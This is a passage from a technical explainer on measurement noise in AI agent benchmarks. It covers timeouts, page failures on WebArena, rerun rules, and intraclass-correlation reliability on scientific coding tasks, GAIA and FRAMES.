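|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.71 |
| Name of the model | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| How to load and call it | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| Full recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agents that knew how to call the model improved with the extra time, while those with only the task description got worse. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents without enough information spend the extra time on an unproductive approach. Agents given the full recipe matched the specialist's score in every finished attempt, so more time could not improve that score.

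In the study, time ranks fourth of the five settings by average effect on the score, far behind information. But this ranking uses only finished attempts, so it leaves out the most direct effect of a time limit, which is that some attempts don't finish. Counting unfinished attempts as zero can change conclusions considerably. Among the three tasks with a gap to close, RNA folding had the highest average over finished attempts (0.85), followed by promoters (0.84) and redshift (0.75). When unfinished attempts count as zero, RNA folding comes last (0.53), behind promoters (0.75) and redshift (0.57).

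The ranking also depends on the model. The main experiment used only the Qwen family, but Wiedmann and colleagues repeated it with Step-3.7-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Information still had the largest effect for Step-3.7-Flash, but the time limit had the largest effect for Claude Sonnet 5 on all three tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 73% of its time running code, more than any of the other models.

### Longer limits and softer deadlines

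Short time limits can make a slow agent look less capable than it is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the slower Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When they extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

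Timeouts are rare when time limits are long. *DeltaScience* (2026) allows 1 to 48 hours for each of 65 scientific tasks, with a median of 8 hours. The strongest systems typically solve a task in 35 to 42 minutes, and only 3–5% of their attempts time out. But an attempt that gets stuck can fail to finish even with a long limit, and one system's results on a single task can include three full scores, one partial score of 64.2 and one timeout.

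The scoring rule determines how much a timeout lowers the score. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives data-science agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes, counts an attempt that exceeds its limit as a timeout even if the agent has already written its predictions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) grades whatever files exist when its five-hour limit expires, so an agent that needed one more minute loses only the work it would have done in that minute. The 3.8% of attempts that reached this limit averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others.

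*CoworkerBench* (2026), a simulation of office work, prevents machine speed from affecting whether agents meet their deadlines. It uses a simulated clock that advances according to what the agent does, for example by 30 seconds for a turn spent only thinking.

Another option is to tell agents how much time they have. Wiedmann and colleagues' published system prompt and example task description mention no time limit, so the agent may not have known when to stop refining its work and submit. Whether a warning would help depends on the model. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set period. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its attempts within 5% of the requested time, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Both were also poor at predicting how long a task would take them, with typical errors of a factor of 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. However,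 agents might respond more carefully to a ten-minute deadline than to a request to work for a full ten minutes.

### Serious attempts and failed ones

Finishing in time does not guarantee a useful answer. A few very poor scores can account for most of the variance, because variance squares each score's distance from the average. Suppose five attempts score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.02. Their standard deviation is 0.31, but without the last attempt it is only 0.02. Reporting only the overall standard deviation would hide that this agent is very consistent except when it fails badly.

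Wiedmann and colleagues therefore analyze finished attempts in two stages, a method known as hurdle analysis. They first check whether an attempt scored clearly better than a trivial answer. The score must exceed 0.1 for RNA folding, where a trivial answer scores 0, and 0.25 for redshift. They then measure how much scores vary among the attempts that pass, which they call genuine.

On redshift, 53.8% of the finished attempts failed the test, compared with 8.7% on RNA folding, 4.7% on the astronomy questions and 0.5% on promoters. This problem isn't visible in the average gap closed on redshift, which is 0.75, because the language model alone does so badly on this task (an R² of −2.70) that guessing the average redshift would close 0.78 of the gap.

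Successful attempts can also differ in their results because of a single discovery. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports repeated attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on six other scientific benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering were fairly consistent, but on one of the benchmarks, PFDelta, a large gain required a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four attempts.

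### From one attempt to an average

In the second stage, Wiedmann and colleagues calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between configurations. It is also the reliability of a single attempt as a way to tell configurations apart. Averaging k attempts leaves the differences between configurations unchanged and divides the within-configuration variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

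k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC).

For genuine attempts at the three tasks with a gap to close, the combined ICC is 0.461. Wiedmann and colleagues aim for a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold. At this ICC, that takes 4(1 − ICC)/ICC = 4.7 attempts, so they recommend about five. Five attempts give a reliability of 5 × 0.461 / (1 + 4 × 0.461) = 0.81.

| Task | ICC, all finished attempts | Attempts needed for 0.8 | ICC, genuine attempts | Attempts needed for 0.8 |
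|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 0.333 | 8.0 | 0.362 | 7.1 |
| Astronomy questions | 0.294 | 9.6 | 0.069 | 54.0 |
| Promoters | 0.479 | 4.4 | 0.497 | 4.1 |
| RNA folding | 0.457 | 4.8 | 0.352 | 7.4 |
| Combined, without astronomy questions | 0.394 | 6.2 | 0.461 | 4.7 |

Five genuine attempts are enough for the promoter task, but not for the redshift or RNA folding tasks. The combined figure pools results after subtracting each task's average, so that differences between tasks don't count as differences between configurations.

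A low ICC can result from configurations that hardly differ, as well as from noisy scores. On the astronomy questions, nearly all configurations made the same mistake, so they differed little. In 99.8% of attempts, they used a specialist model that answers only 67% of the questions correctly, although the language model alone gets 97% right. The figure of 54 attempts for these questions therefore does not mean that the scores were especially noisy.

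For the same reason, five attempts may be far too few to compare two similar agents. The 432 configurations range from a bare task description to a complete recipe, so they are relatively easy to tell apart. If they differed by only half as much, the between-configuration variance would be a quarter as large, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 19 attempts.

Reliability is also a poor indicator of how accurate any one configuration's score is. With five finished attempts, the 95% margin of error for a configuration's average is about ±0.10 on RNA folding, where the specialist scores 0.735, and about ±0.69 on redshift, where the specialist scores 0.753.

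These numbers count only attempts that finished and passed the test, so an experimenter has to start more. On RNA folding, 61.7% of attempts finished and 91.3% of those were genuine, so getting 7.4 genuine attempts requires starting about 13. Based on the range for repeated attempts calculated above, differences between configurations account for 19–39% of the variance in whether an attempt at the RNA task finishes. Comparing configurations' completion rates with a reliability of 0.8 would therefore take between 6 and 17 attempts per configuration.

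## WebArena and other web tasks: pages that fail or change

In the scientific tasks, every attempt started from the same data files. A web agent instead relies on pages it loads from a server as it works, and the same page can load slowly, fail to load or come back with different content.

Web agents typically work from either a page's accessibility tree or a screenshot. The tree is a text outline that lists a role, a name and an identification number for each button, link or text box, and the agent replies with a command such as "click element 1381". An agent working from a screenshot gives the pixel coordinates of the spot to click. This choice can change the average score substantially. In *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini solved 83.1% of 2,910 short web-page tasks with a screenshot and the tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot alone.

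The harness also has to carry out each action correctly. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent whose clicks all landed at three quarters of the intended coordinates, because the model received a shrunken image and the harness did not scale its coordinates back up. With this fixed and some smaller changes made, the agent solved 20 of 24 tasks instead of 8. Repeated runs would not have revealed this systematic error.

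### What differs between two attempts

Timing is one source of run-to-run variance. If the agent looks at a page before a menu has opened, it may conclude that its click failed and try something else. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, also list timeouts, intermittent server errors, and the small arithmetic differences that remain at temperature 0.

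Element numbers can also change between page loads. BrowserGym, which connects many agents to a browser, assigns them dynamically, so a button may have a new number after the page reloads. This doesn't affect an agent that reads the page before every action, but one that replays a stored sequence of clicks may click the wrong element or nothing at all.

Earlier tasks can leave changes on a site that affect later ones. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, is to buy the highest-rated ceiling light above a certain price, and another is to change the delivery address for "my most recent order". If nobody resets the shop in between, which order the second task refers to depends on whether the agent made a purchase in the first.

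Some chance errors start with the model and then persist. In 15 of Han's 305 attempts, the model added a stray end-of-turn chat marker, which the harness typed into search boxes. The model then read its earlier replies and kept repeating the marker. Han could score 13 of these attempts, and only one succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the unaffected attempts.

### Self-hosted sites, copies and live sites

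WebArena reduces these differences by running its websites in containers that the experimenter controls. The sites include a shop, a forum and a copy of the software platform GitLab. Nobody else edits their content, and the experimenter can restore it. Even so, Hajimiri and colleagues left out the map site because it was unreliable, and *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) left it out because of setup problems.

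The REAL benchmark uses deterministic copies of well-known sites such as Amazon and Uber, so the content stays fixed. Its developers host the copies online, which leaves experimenters nothing to install, but the agent still reaches the sites over the internet. WebVoyager uses 15 live websites, whose owners can change a page or block an agent at any time.

Han's results show that live tasks can quickly go out of date. The agent competed in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a contest on live websites, and Han developed it on 100 public tasks from the same benchmark. Sixteen of the sites were unreachable from Han's network. In 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer, so that later readers can tell whether an agent's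 answer was wrong or the reference answer was outdated.

These problems mostly change the average score between months and between laboratories, because tasks on a blocked site fail in every run. A team on another network might be able to reach some of the 16 sites and get a higher score with the same agent.

The contest also shows how hard it is to measure progress on live sites with single runs. Han submitted four versions, which scored 31, 41, 46 and 57 out of 100 hidden tasks. If their results varied about as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5's did on Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation was about 3 points for each score and about 4 points for the difference between two scores. The step from 41 to 46 could then easily be chance, but the rise from 31 to 57 is too large to be. The first version got through only 79 of the 100 tasks before the contest's time limit, and Han estimates that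 getting through more tasks accounted for 7 of the 10 points the second version gained.

### Four agent designs, three runs each

Hajimiri and colleagues ran four agent designs on 655 WebArena tasks with three models, three times each. One design is a plain agent that takes up to 15 steps per task. The other three take up to 10 steps and spend the rest of their budget on learning from earlier tasks:

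- AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) writes down general workflows from attempts that seem to have succeeded.
- ASI (Agent Skill Induction) turns successful sequences of actions into small Python functions.
- ReasoningBank stores short lessons from both successes and failures.

The plain agent had the highest average with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of the tasks, compared with 41.0% for ASI, the best of the learning designs.

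On the 187 shopping tasks, the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash solved 47.8% on average over three runs. It solved 79 tasks (42.3%) in every run, 22 in only one or two runs, and 86 in none, so it solved 54.0% at least once. The 22 tasks with mixed results imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.4 points, reasonably close to the observed 1.9 points. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the expected standard deviation would have been 3.7 points.

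The share of shopping tasks with mixed results ranged from 11% to 19% across the twelve combinations of model and design. This is enough to change which design wins in a single run. The table shows the number of tasks solved in each run for three comparisons.

| Model and tasks | Design | Run a | Run b | Run c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 106 forum tasks | Plain | 51 | 50 | 50 | 47.5% |
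| | AWM | 52 | 49 | 50 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 106 forum tasks | Plain | 41 | 38 | 31 | 34.6% |
| | ASI | 28 | 32 | 32 | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, all 655 tasks | Plain | 277 | 277 | 274 | 42.1% |
| | ASI | 277 | 260 | 252 | 40.2% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, AWM completes one more task than the other design in the first run, one fewer in the second and the same number in the third, so their averages are equal. A researcher who ran the comparison only once could have reported any of these results.

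This can happen even when the gap is larger. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent leads ASI by almost 6 points on average but loses in run c. With Qwen, even a run over all 655 tasks could have ended in a tie, although the plain agent led by 22 tasks in run c.

### When one failure affects later tasks

The learning designs work through the tasks in order and use what they learn from each task on later ones. If a page fails to load during one task, the agent may not store a workflow it would otherwise have learned, and must then do every later task without it. Rerunning the failed task afterwards corrects that task's result but not the later ones. A rerun is enough for the plain agent because its tasks are independent.

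Wrong lessons can spread in the same way. A language model judges which attempts succeeded based on the agent's own account and sometimes the final page, but not the pages in between. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 49.5% of the times AWM stored a workflow, the attempt had actually failed. On the forum tasks the share was 10.9%, which may help explain why AWM did better there.

ASI tests each new function before storing it, but a broken function can still pass. If the function fails because an element number has changed, the agent can finish the task by other means, and ASI then stores the function as a success. With GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of functions failed immediately in their shopping tests, and more than half of these tests still counted as passed.

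In tests by Hajimiri and colleagues, learning agents' scores varied about as much between runs as a plain agent's. Over the twelve combinations of model and website, the typical run-to-run standard deviation was 2.0 points for the plain agent and 2.0 to 2.1 points for the three learning designs. They still warn that single runs are especially unreliable for learning agents, whose scores one would expect to be noisier.

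A simple example suggests why the effect is hard to see. Suppose an agent learns a useful workflow in 80% of runs, and the workflow raises its success rate on 20 of the 187 shopping tasks from 50% to 70%. Runs with the workflow solve four more tasks on average, which adds a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Combined with 1.4 points of ordinary variation, the total is only 1.7 points, an increase far too small to detect with three runs. Hajimiri and colleagues also reran tasks that failed because of infrastructure problems before starting the next task, which removed some of the inherited failures.

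### Breaking pages deliberately

Kara and colleagues measured what page failures do to an agent by causing them. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the website, and had it alter some of the responses. It produced three kinds of fault:

- Network errors: after a 10-second delay, the agent gets an error page instead of the page it requested.
- Server errors: the website appears to return error code 500, which usually means a temporary fault on the server.
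- JavaScript delays: the code that makes a page interactive arrives 10 seconds late, so buttons may do nothing and images may be missing.

A person would normally reload the page in all three cases. In some tests, Kara and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to do so. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
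| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

The proxy itself did not lower the scores. The agent often gave up early, and its average number of steps on WebArena fell from 12.6 to about 3 under either error. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its developers had programmed it to go to Google when a page failed and continue from there.

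The reload instruction recovered part of the loss on WebArena. On WebVoyager, it recovered almost all of the loss according to the study's table, but the text puts the improvement under server errors at only 0.25%, so the WebVoyager result is doubtful. On REAL, the apparent drop from 4.5% to 3.6% is a difference of one task.

JavaScript delays had less consistent effects. They hardly affected WebVoyager, whose live sites load so many JavaScript files that delaying five of them made little difference. WebArena and REAL load fewer, so each delay lowered performance more. The software that controls the browser also mattered. Delays of more than 5 seconds hurt the agents on WebArena and REAL, which use Playwright, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, got worse only beyond 30 seconds.

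All of these scores come from GPT-4o, which solved 12.4% of WebArena tasks even without faults. The mechanism still applies, but the size of the effect is out of date. A more recent experiment suggests that strong models cope well with at least one mild version of the problem. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) sped up a desktop environment so much that screenshots could arrive before a program had responded to a click. GPT-6 Astra then spent more time waiting and requested more screenshots. Its average time per task rose from 90 to 99 seconds, but its score barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.4%. The desktop had no error pages, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles a failed server.

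Page failures add run-to-run variance when they affect only some attempts, as changing conditions do on Terminal-Bench. Suppose an agent always solves a task when the site works and recovers from half of page failures. If 10% of attempts have a page failure, its success rate drops to 95% and its within-task variance rises from zero to about 0.05. For a task the agent never solves, the variance stays at zero. Page failures therefore add the most noise to tasks the agent would otherwise solve reliably.

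### Results that hardly vary

Some agents get nearly the same results every time. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none. Counting partial credit, its scores on 48 of the 50 tasks were identical in every run.

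Four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. Each task is worth 2 percentage points, so the two unstable tasks must both have failed in the same run. This may be a coincidence, since two tasks that each fail once in five runs have a one in five chance of failing in the same run.

The standard deviation is slightly larger than the 1.5 points typical of SWE-bench Verified, but only because there are so few tasks. The average within-task variance is about 0.008, a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's on Terminal-Bench. With 500 tasks and the same average variance, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

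Several features of the test probably contribute. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the desktop, so earlier tasks leave nothing behind. Before choosing the 50 tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues removed 74 of OSWorld's 369 because at least one of three reviewers thought they depended on a live public service. The agent also needed only about six rounds of actions per task, which gives it few chances to go wrong. But the most direct reason is that the agent nearly always solves 44 of these tasks and never solves the other six.

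ComponentBench seems to offer further evidence that results are stable. Each task involves a single part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and the tasks take a person 2.7 steps on average. Guan and colleagues ran four models twice on 278 of these tasks, each with two ways of seeing and controlling the page. The pass rates of the two runs never differed by more than 1.4 points.

Results on individual tasks were less stable than the totals. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, solved 52.5% of tasks in both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed between success and failure, 24 in each direction. The formula for two runs gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points for this many changes. Two such runs would typically differ by 2 or 3 points, so the identical totals were luck.

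Across all eight combinations, the changed tasks imply standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. If changes in either direction are equally likely, pairs of totals as close as these would occur only about one time in twelve. ComponentBench scores are therefore probably less stable than the 1.4-point maximum suggests.

Results on short tasks can also vary from run to run. GPT-5 mini's within-task variance, 0.086, is about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's on Terminal-Bench, where an attempt can last for hours. Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 95% of the tasks with a richer set of browser tools, had a variance of only 0.013. Results changed mostly on medium and hard tasks, especially those that involve dragging or sliders. The environment has fewer chances to affect the result of a short task, but an agent that only sometimes places a slider correctly will still get mixed results.

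### Which failed attempts to repeat

The studies in this section have different rules for repeating an attempt after a browser crashes or a server goes down. Hajimiri and colleagues reran a task when they identified an infrastructure failure. Aggarwal and colleagues also retried after infrastructure failures, but counted failures by the agent. The WebRetriever Challenge let teams retry a single step, such as a failed request to the model, but not repeat a task once it had started.

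Repeating an attempt removes noise if the fault was unrelated to the agent. The new attempt then has the same chance of success as any other on a working site, and the score no longer depends on how often the servers failed. The same applies to the killed containers on Terminal-Bench, unless the agent's memory use caused the crash.

Repeating attempts because they failed is different. If an agent solves a task with probability p and gets a second try after every failure, its success rate becomes

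p + (1 − p)p = p + p(1 − p),

which is pass@2. The gain, p(1 − p), is the within-task variance. Rerunning failures therefore inflates the score most on benchmarks where results vary most.

On the shopping tasks, rerunning each failure once would raise the plain agent's score from 47.8% to 51.7%, and a second rerun would raise it to 54.0%. ASI solved 44.7% on average, but with one rerun it would reach 49.4% and appear better than the plain agent with no reruns. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one rerun would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 8 points. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, it would raise GPT-6 Astra's rate of full success by only 0.8 points, from 87.2% to 88.0%.

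Experimenters can easily inflate a score by checking only failed attempts for infrastructure problems and rerunning those that had one, because some of those problems will not have affected the result. Suppose the logs show a slow page in 20% of attempts, the delay never affects the result, and the agent succeeds half the time. Rerunning all the flagged attempts leaves the expected score at 50%, but rerunning only the flagged failures raises it to 55%. To avoid this, the rule for rerunning attempts has to depend only on the logged fault and apply to successful attempts as well.

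Even this rule can favour short attempts, because an attempt that loads more pages is more likely to meet a fault. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes equally often. The short one needs 10 page loads and works 90% of the time, while the long one needs 50 loads and works 50% of the time, so the agent succeeds 70% of the time when no pages fail. If 1% of loads fail and the experimenter restarts the attempt after each failure, the restarts replace more long attempts than short ones, and the success rate rises to 74%. Reloading the failed page and letting the agent continue avoids this bias, as long as the reload restores the page exactly as it would have been without the failure.

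## GAIA: sixty-four attempts at every question

A research agent also works with web pages, but only its final answer counts. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are tedious rather than difficult for a person, each with one short correct answer. People answered 92% correctly, taking from 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 on the most complex. The questions have three levels, based mainly on how many steps and tools a person needed:

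- Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps. One question asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website.
- Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools. One question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard given on Wikipedia.
- Level 3 can take any number of steps. One question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member spent the fewest minutes in space.

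Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. Each model attempted every question 64 times, for a total of 21,120 attempts. Each attempt had a limit of 120 seconds, and timeouts and unrecoverable errors counted as wrong answers. o4-mini compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

### Calculating the ICC

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here means the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between questions. Readers can work it out by hand for an agent that attempts three questions four times each and gets the first right four times, the second twice and the third never.

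The question averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the overall average is 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0 and 0.25. Dividing their sum by one less than the number of questions gives a between-task variance of 0.25.

Only the second question has mixed results. Its four outcomes each lie 0.5 from their average, so their squared distances add up to 1. Dividing by one less than the number of attempts gives 0.33. The other two questions contribute zero, so the average within-task variance is 0.11, and

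ICC = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11) = 0.69.

Mustahsan and colleagues rate an ICC of 0.75 or higher as good and one below 0.5 as poor, following guidelines from medical research. They argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises.

### Results by level

The last two columns of the table follow from the published between-task variance and ICC. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the between-task variance is 0.019, so the within-task variance is 0.019 × (1 − 0.304) / 0.304 = 0.044. Dividing by 26 questions and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

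| Questions | Model | Correct | ICC | Within-task variance | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 3.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 3.2 |
| Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 2.7 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 2.7 |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 6.0 |

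GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o on every level, but its score is steadier only on Level 1. On Level 3, its ICC is twice GPT-4o's, yet its results vary more between attempts and its average is noisier. Over all 165 questions, both models have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues call single-run results for GPT-4o on Level 3 essentially unreliable. This is fair relative to the model's low score, since it answers 1.7 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. In percentage points, though, a single run gives a closer estimate of GPT-4o's true score than of GPT-5's.

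### Why the ICC and the noise can disagree

The total variance of pass/fail outcomes is s(1 − s) for an average score s. With v for the within-task variance, and ignoring small corrections for the number of questions and attempts,

ICC = 1 − v / [s(1 − s)].

The ICC therefore compares the within-task variance with the largest value it could have at that average. GPT-4o fails nearly every Level 3 question, so its total variance is only 0.062, and its within-task variance of 0.044 is most of that. GPT-5 almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. Its total variance is 0.247, so its within-task variance of 0.094 is a much smaller share.

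Two agents can have equally noisy scores but very different ICCs. If both have a within-task variance of 0.05, an agent that averages 50% has an ICC of 0.80, while one that averages 7% has an ICC of 0.23. On 26 questions, both agents' scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Studies of people have run into the same problem. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* reports lower ICCs for health states with greater cognitive impairment. The ICCs were low because the scores hardly differed, as on the astronomy questions, and not because the ratings were inconsistent. *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)* defends the ICC as a way to tell people apart, but recommends the within-person standard deviation for expressing trial-to-trial differences in the original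 units of measurement.

On GAIA, the ICC compares questions instead of people. A high ICC means that a single attempt at each question is a good guide to which ones are hard for that agent, which helps in choosing questions to study more closely. By the averaging formula used for the scientific coding tasks, identifying which Level 3 questions are hard for GPT-5 with a reliability of 0.8 takes two or three attempts at each question, compared with about nine for GPT-4o.

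The Level 3 scores alone show that GPT-5's gain was not lucky sampling, though Mustahsan and colleagues also take the doubled ICC as a sign of this. The gap is 37.6 points, about five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. With 64 runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores is below 1 point.

Their proposal to use the ICC as a tiebreaker is better justified. If two agents have the same average on the same questions, their total variance is the same, so the one with the higher ICC is more consistent. In their example, two agents score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. On 100 questions, the run-to-run standard deviation would be about 2.6 points for the first agent and 3.7 for the second.

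### FRAMES: the most accurate agent has the lowest ICC

FRAMES, from *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024), has 824 questions whose answers require facts from several documents. Mustahsan and colleagues picked 50 at random and ran eight setups 64 times each. The GPT-5 and Claude setups had web search, and GPT-4o ran with and without it.

| Model | Correct | ICC | Within-task variance | Standard deviation of one run |
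|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with search | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 0.655 | 0.076 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66.4% | 0.689 | 0.070 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, with search | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 0.713 | 0.070 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.8% | 0.663 | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 38.2% | 0.712 | 0.069 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.2% | 0.617 | 0.105 | 4.6 |

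GPT-5 has the highest score and the lowest ICC, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe it as the least stable of the three GPT setups. They are right, since its within-task variance is also higher than GPT-4o's. But Qwen3-235B's score is noisier than GPT-5's, even though its ICC is higher.

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o with search by 13.8 points, and after 64 runs the difference between their averages on these 50 questions has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Accepting a gain only when the ICC also rises would cast doubt on this lead, even though run-to-run variance is too small to explain it. There is more reason to question whether these 50 questions represent the other 774, which the ICC does not measure.

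The comparison between FRAMES and GAIA has the same weakness. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that FRAMES gives a "clean evaluation" while chance heavily influences GAIA Level 3, because GPT-4o's ICC is above 0.7 on FRAMES and 0.304 on Level 3. But GPT-4o's answers vary more between attempts on a typical FRAMES question than on a typical Level 3 question, with a within-task variance of at least 0.063 compared with 0.044. Its ICC is higher on FRAMES because it gets far more of the questions right.

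### What the time limit and the grader add

A two-minute timeout is short for questions that take people 6 to 17 minutes, and it can raise or lower the ICC. If the agent finishes a question in time on only some attempts, the timeout can raise the within-task variance and lower the ICC. If the agent never finishes in time, the question looks hard rather than unstable, which can raise the between-task variance and therefore the ICC.

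Mustahsan and colleagues do not report how many attempts timed out. GPT-5 answered 55% correctly across the three levels. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 62.8% on the same 165 questions in a different harness. The time limit may explain part of the gap, but the tools and grading also differed.

GAIA's own grader requires a nearly exact match with the reference answer. The instructions to o4-mini required only that the response contain the reference answer. A response that hedges between two candidates could therefore pass, which would raise the average score.

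A model grader can also grade the same answer differently each time. Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller (2020), in *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?*, prove that such measurement error increases the within-group variance and lowers the ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues did not check whether o4-mini graded consistently, but expected any inconsistency to have a minimal effect.

Even a small grader error rate would matter on Level 3. Suppose o4-mini gave a random wrong verdict 2% of the time. On a question the agent never solves, the grader alone would produce a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02. Correcting GPT-4o's published figures for this error would lower its within-task variance from 0.044 to 0.026 and raise its ICC from 0.30 to 0.44. GPT-5's ICC would rise less, from 0.63 to 0.68.

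*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, measured this effect by grading the same saved attempts three times for each of two models. Regrading alone gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three complete reruns of the same models, possibly in a slightly different setup, gave 1.21 and 0.70 points. With only three repeats these numbers are rough, but they suggest that a model grader can contribute a large part of the measured spread.

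### How many attempts an ICC needs

Mustahsan and colleagues recalculated the ICC with fewer attempts per question and found that it fell as they added attempts. They judged that it settled by 8 to 16 attempts on Levels 1 and 2 and by about 32 on Level 3.

Most of this decline comes from their formula. They estimate the between-task variance from each question's average, which partly reflects luck because the number of attempts is limited. With T attempts, this luck adds v/T to the estimate, and the usual formula for this type of ICC subtracts that amount. In the worked example with three questions, the correction lowers the between-task variance from 0.25 to 0.22 and the ICC from 0.69 to 0.67.

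The same correction nearly removes the trend for GPT-5 on Level 3:

| Attempts per question | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o, corrected | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.20 | 0.686 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.27 | 0.658 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.28 | 0.636 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.29 | 0.631 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.30 | 0.631 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.30 | 0.629 | 0.63 |

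On Levels 1 and 2, the corrected values for two attempts are also within 0.02 of those for 64 attempts. GPT-4o on Level 3 is the exception, probably because two attempts at each of the 26 questions produce only three or four correct answers.

The published values follow the correction so closely that they are probably averages over many different groups of attempts. A single pair of runs would be much less precise. Between two runs of GPT-5, about five (give or take two) of the 26 Level 3 questions would change result, so an ICC estimated from that pair could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

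Beyond about eight attempts per question, the precision of the ICC estimate is limited more by the number of questions than by the number of attempts. Under a standard approximation that assumes scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of GPT-5's Level 3 ICC is about 0.12 with two attempts, 0.08 with eight and 0.07 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03, which would require about 120 such questions, however many times the agent attempted each one.

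A success rate is easier to estimate than an ICC, which requires at least two attempts per question. Even one attempt per question gives an unbiased average success rate. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the standard deviation of that average falls from 6.0 points with one attempt to 2.1 with eight and 0.8 with 64.

### Research agents since 2025

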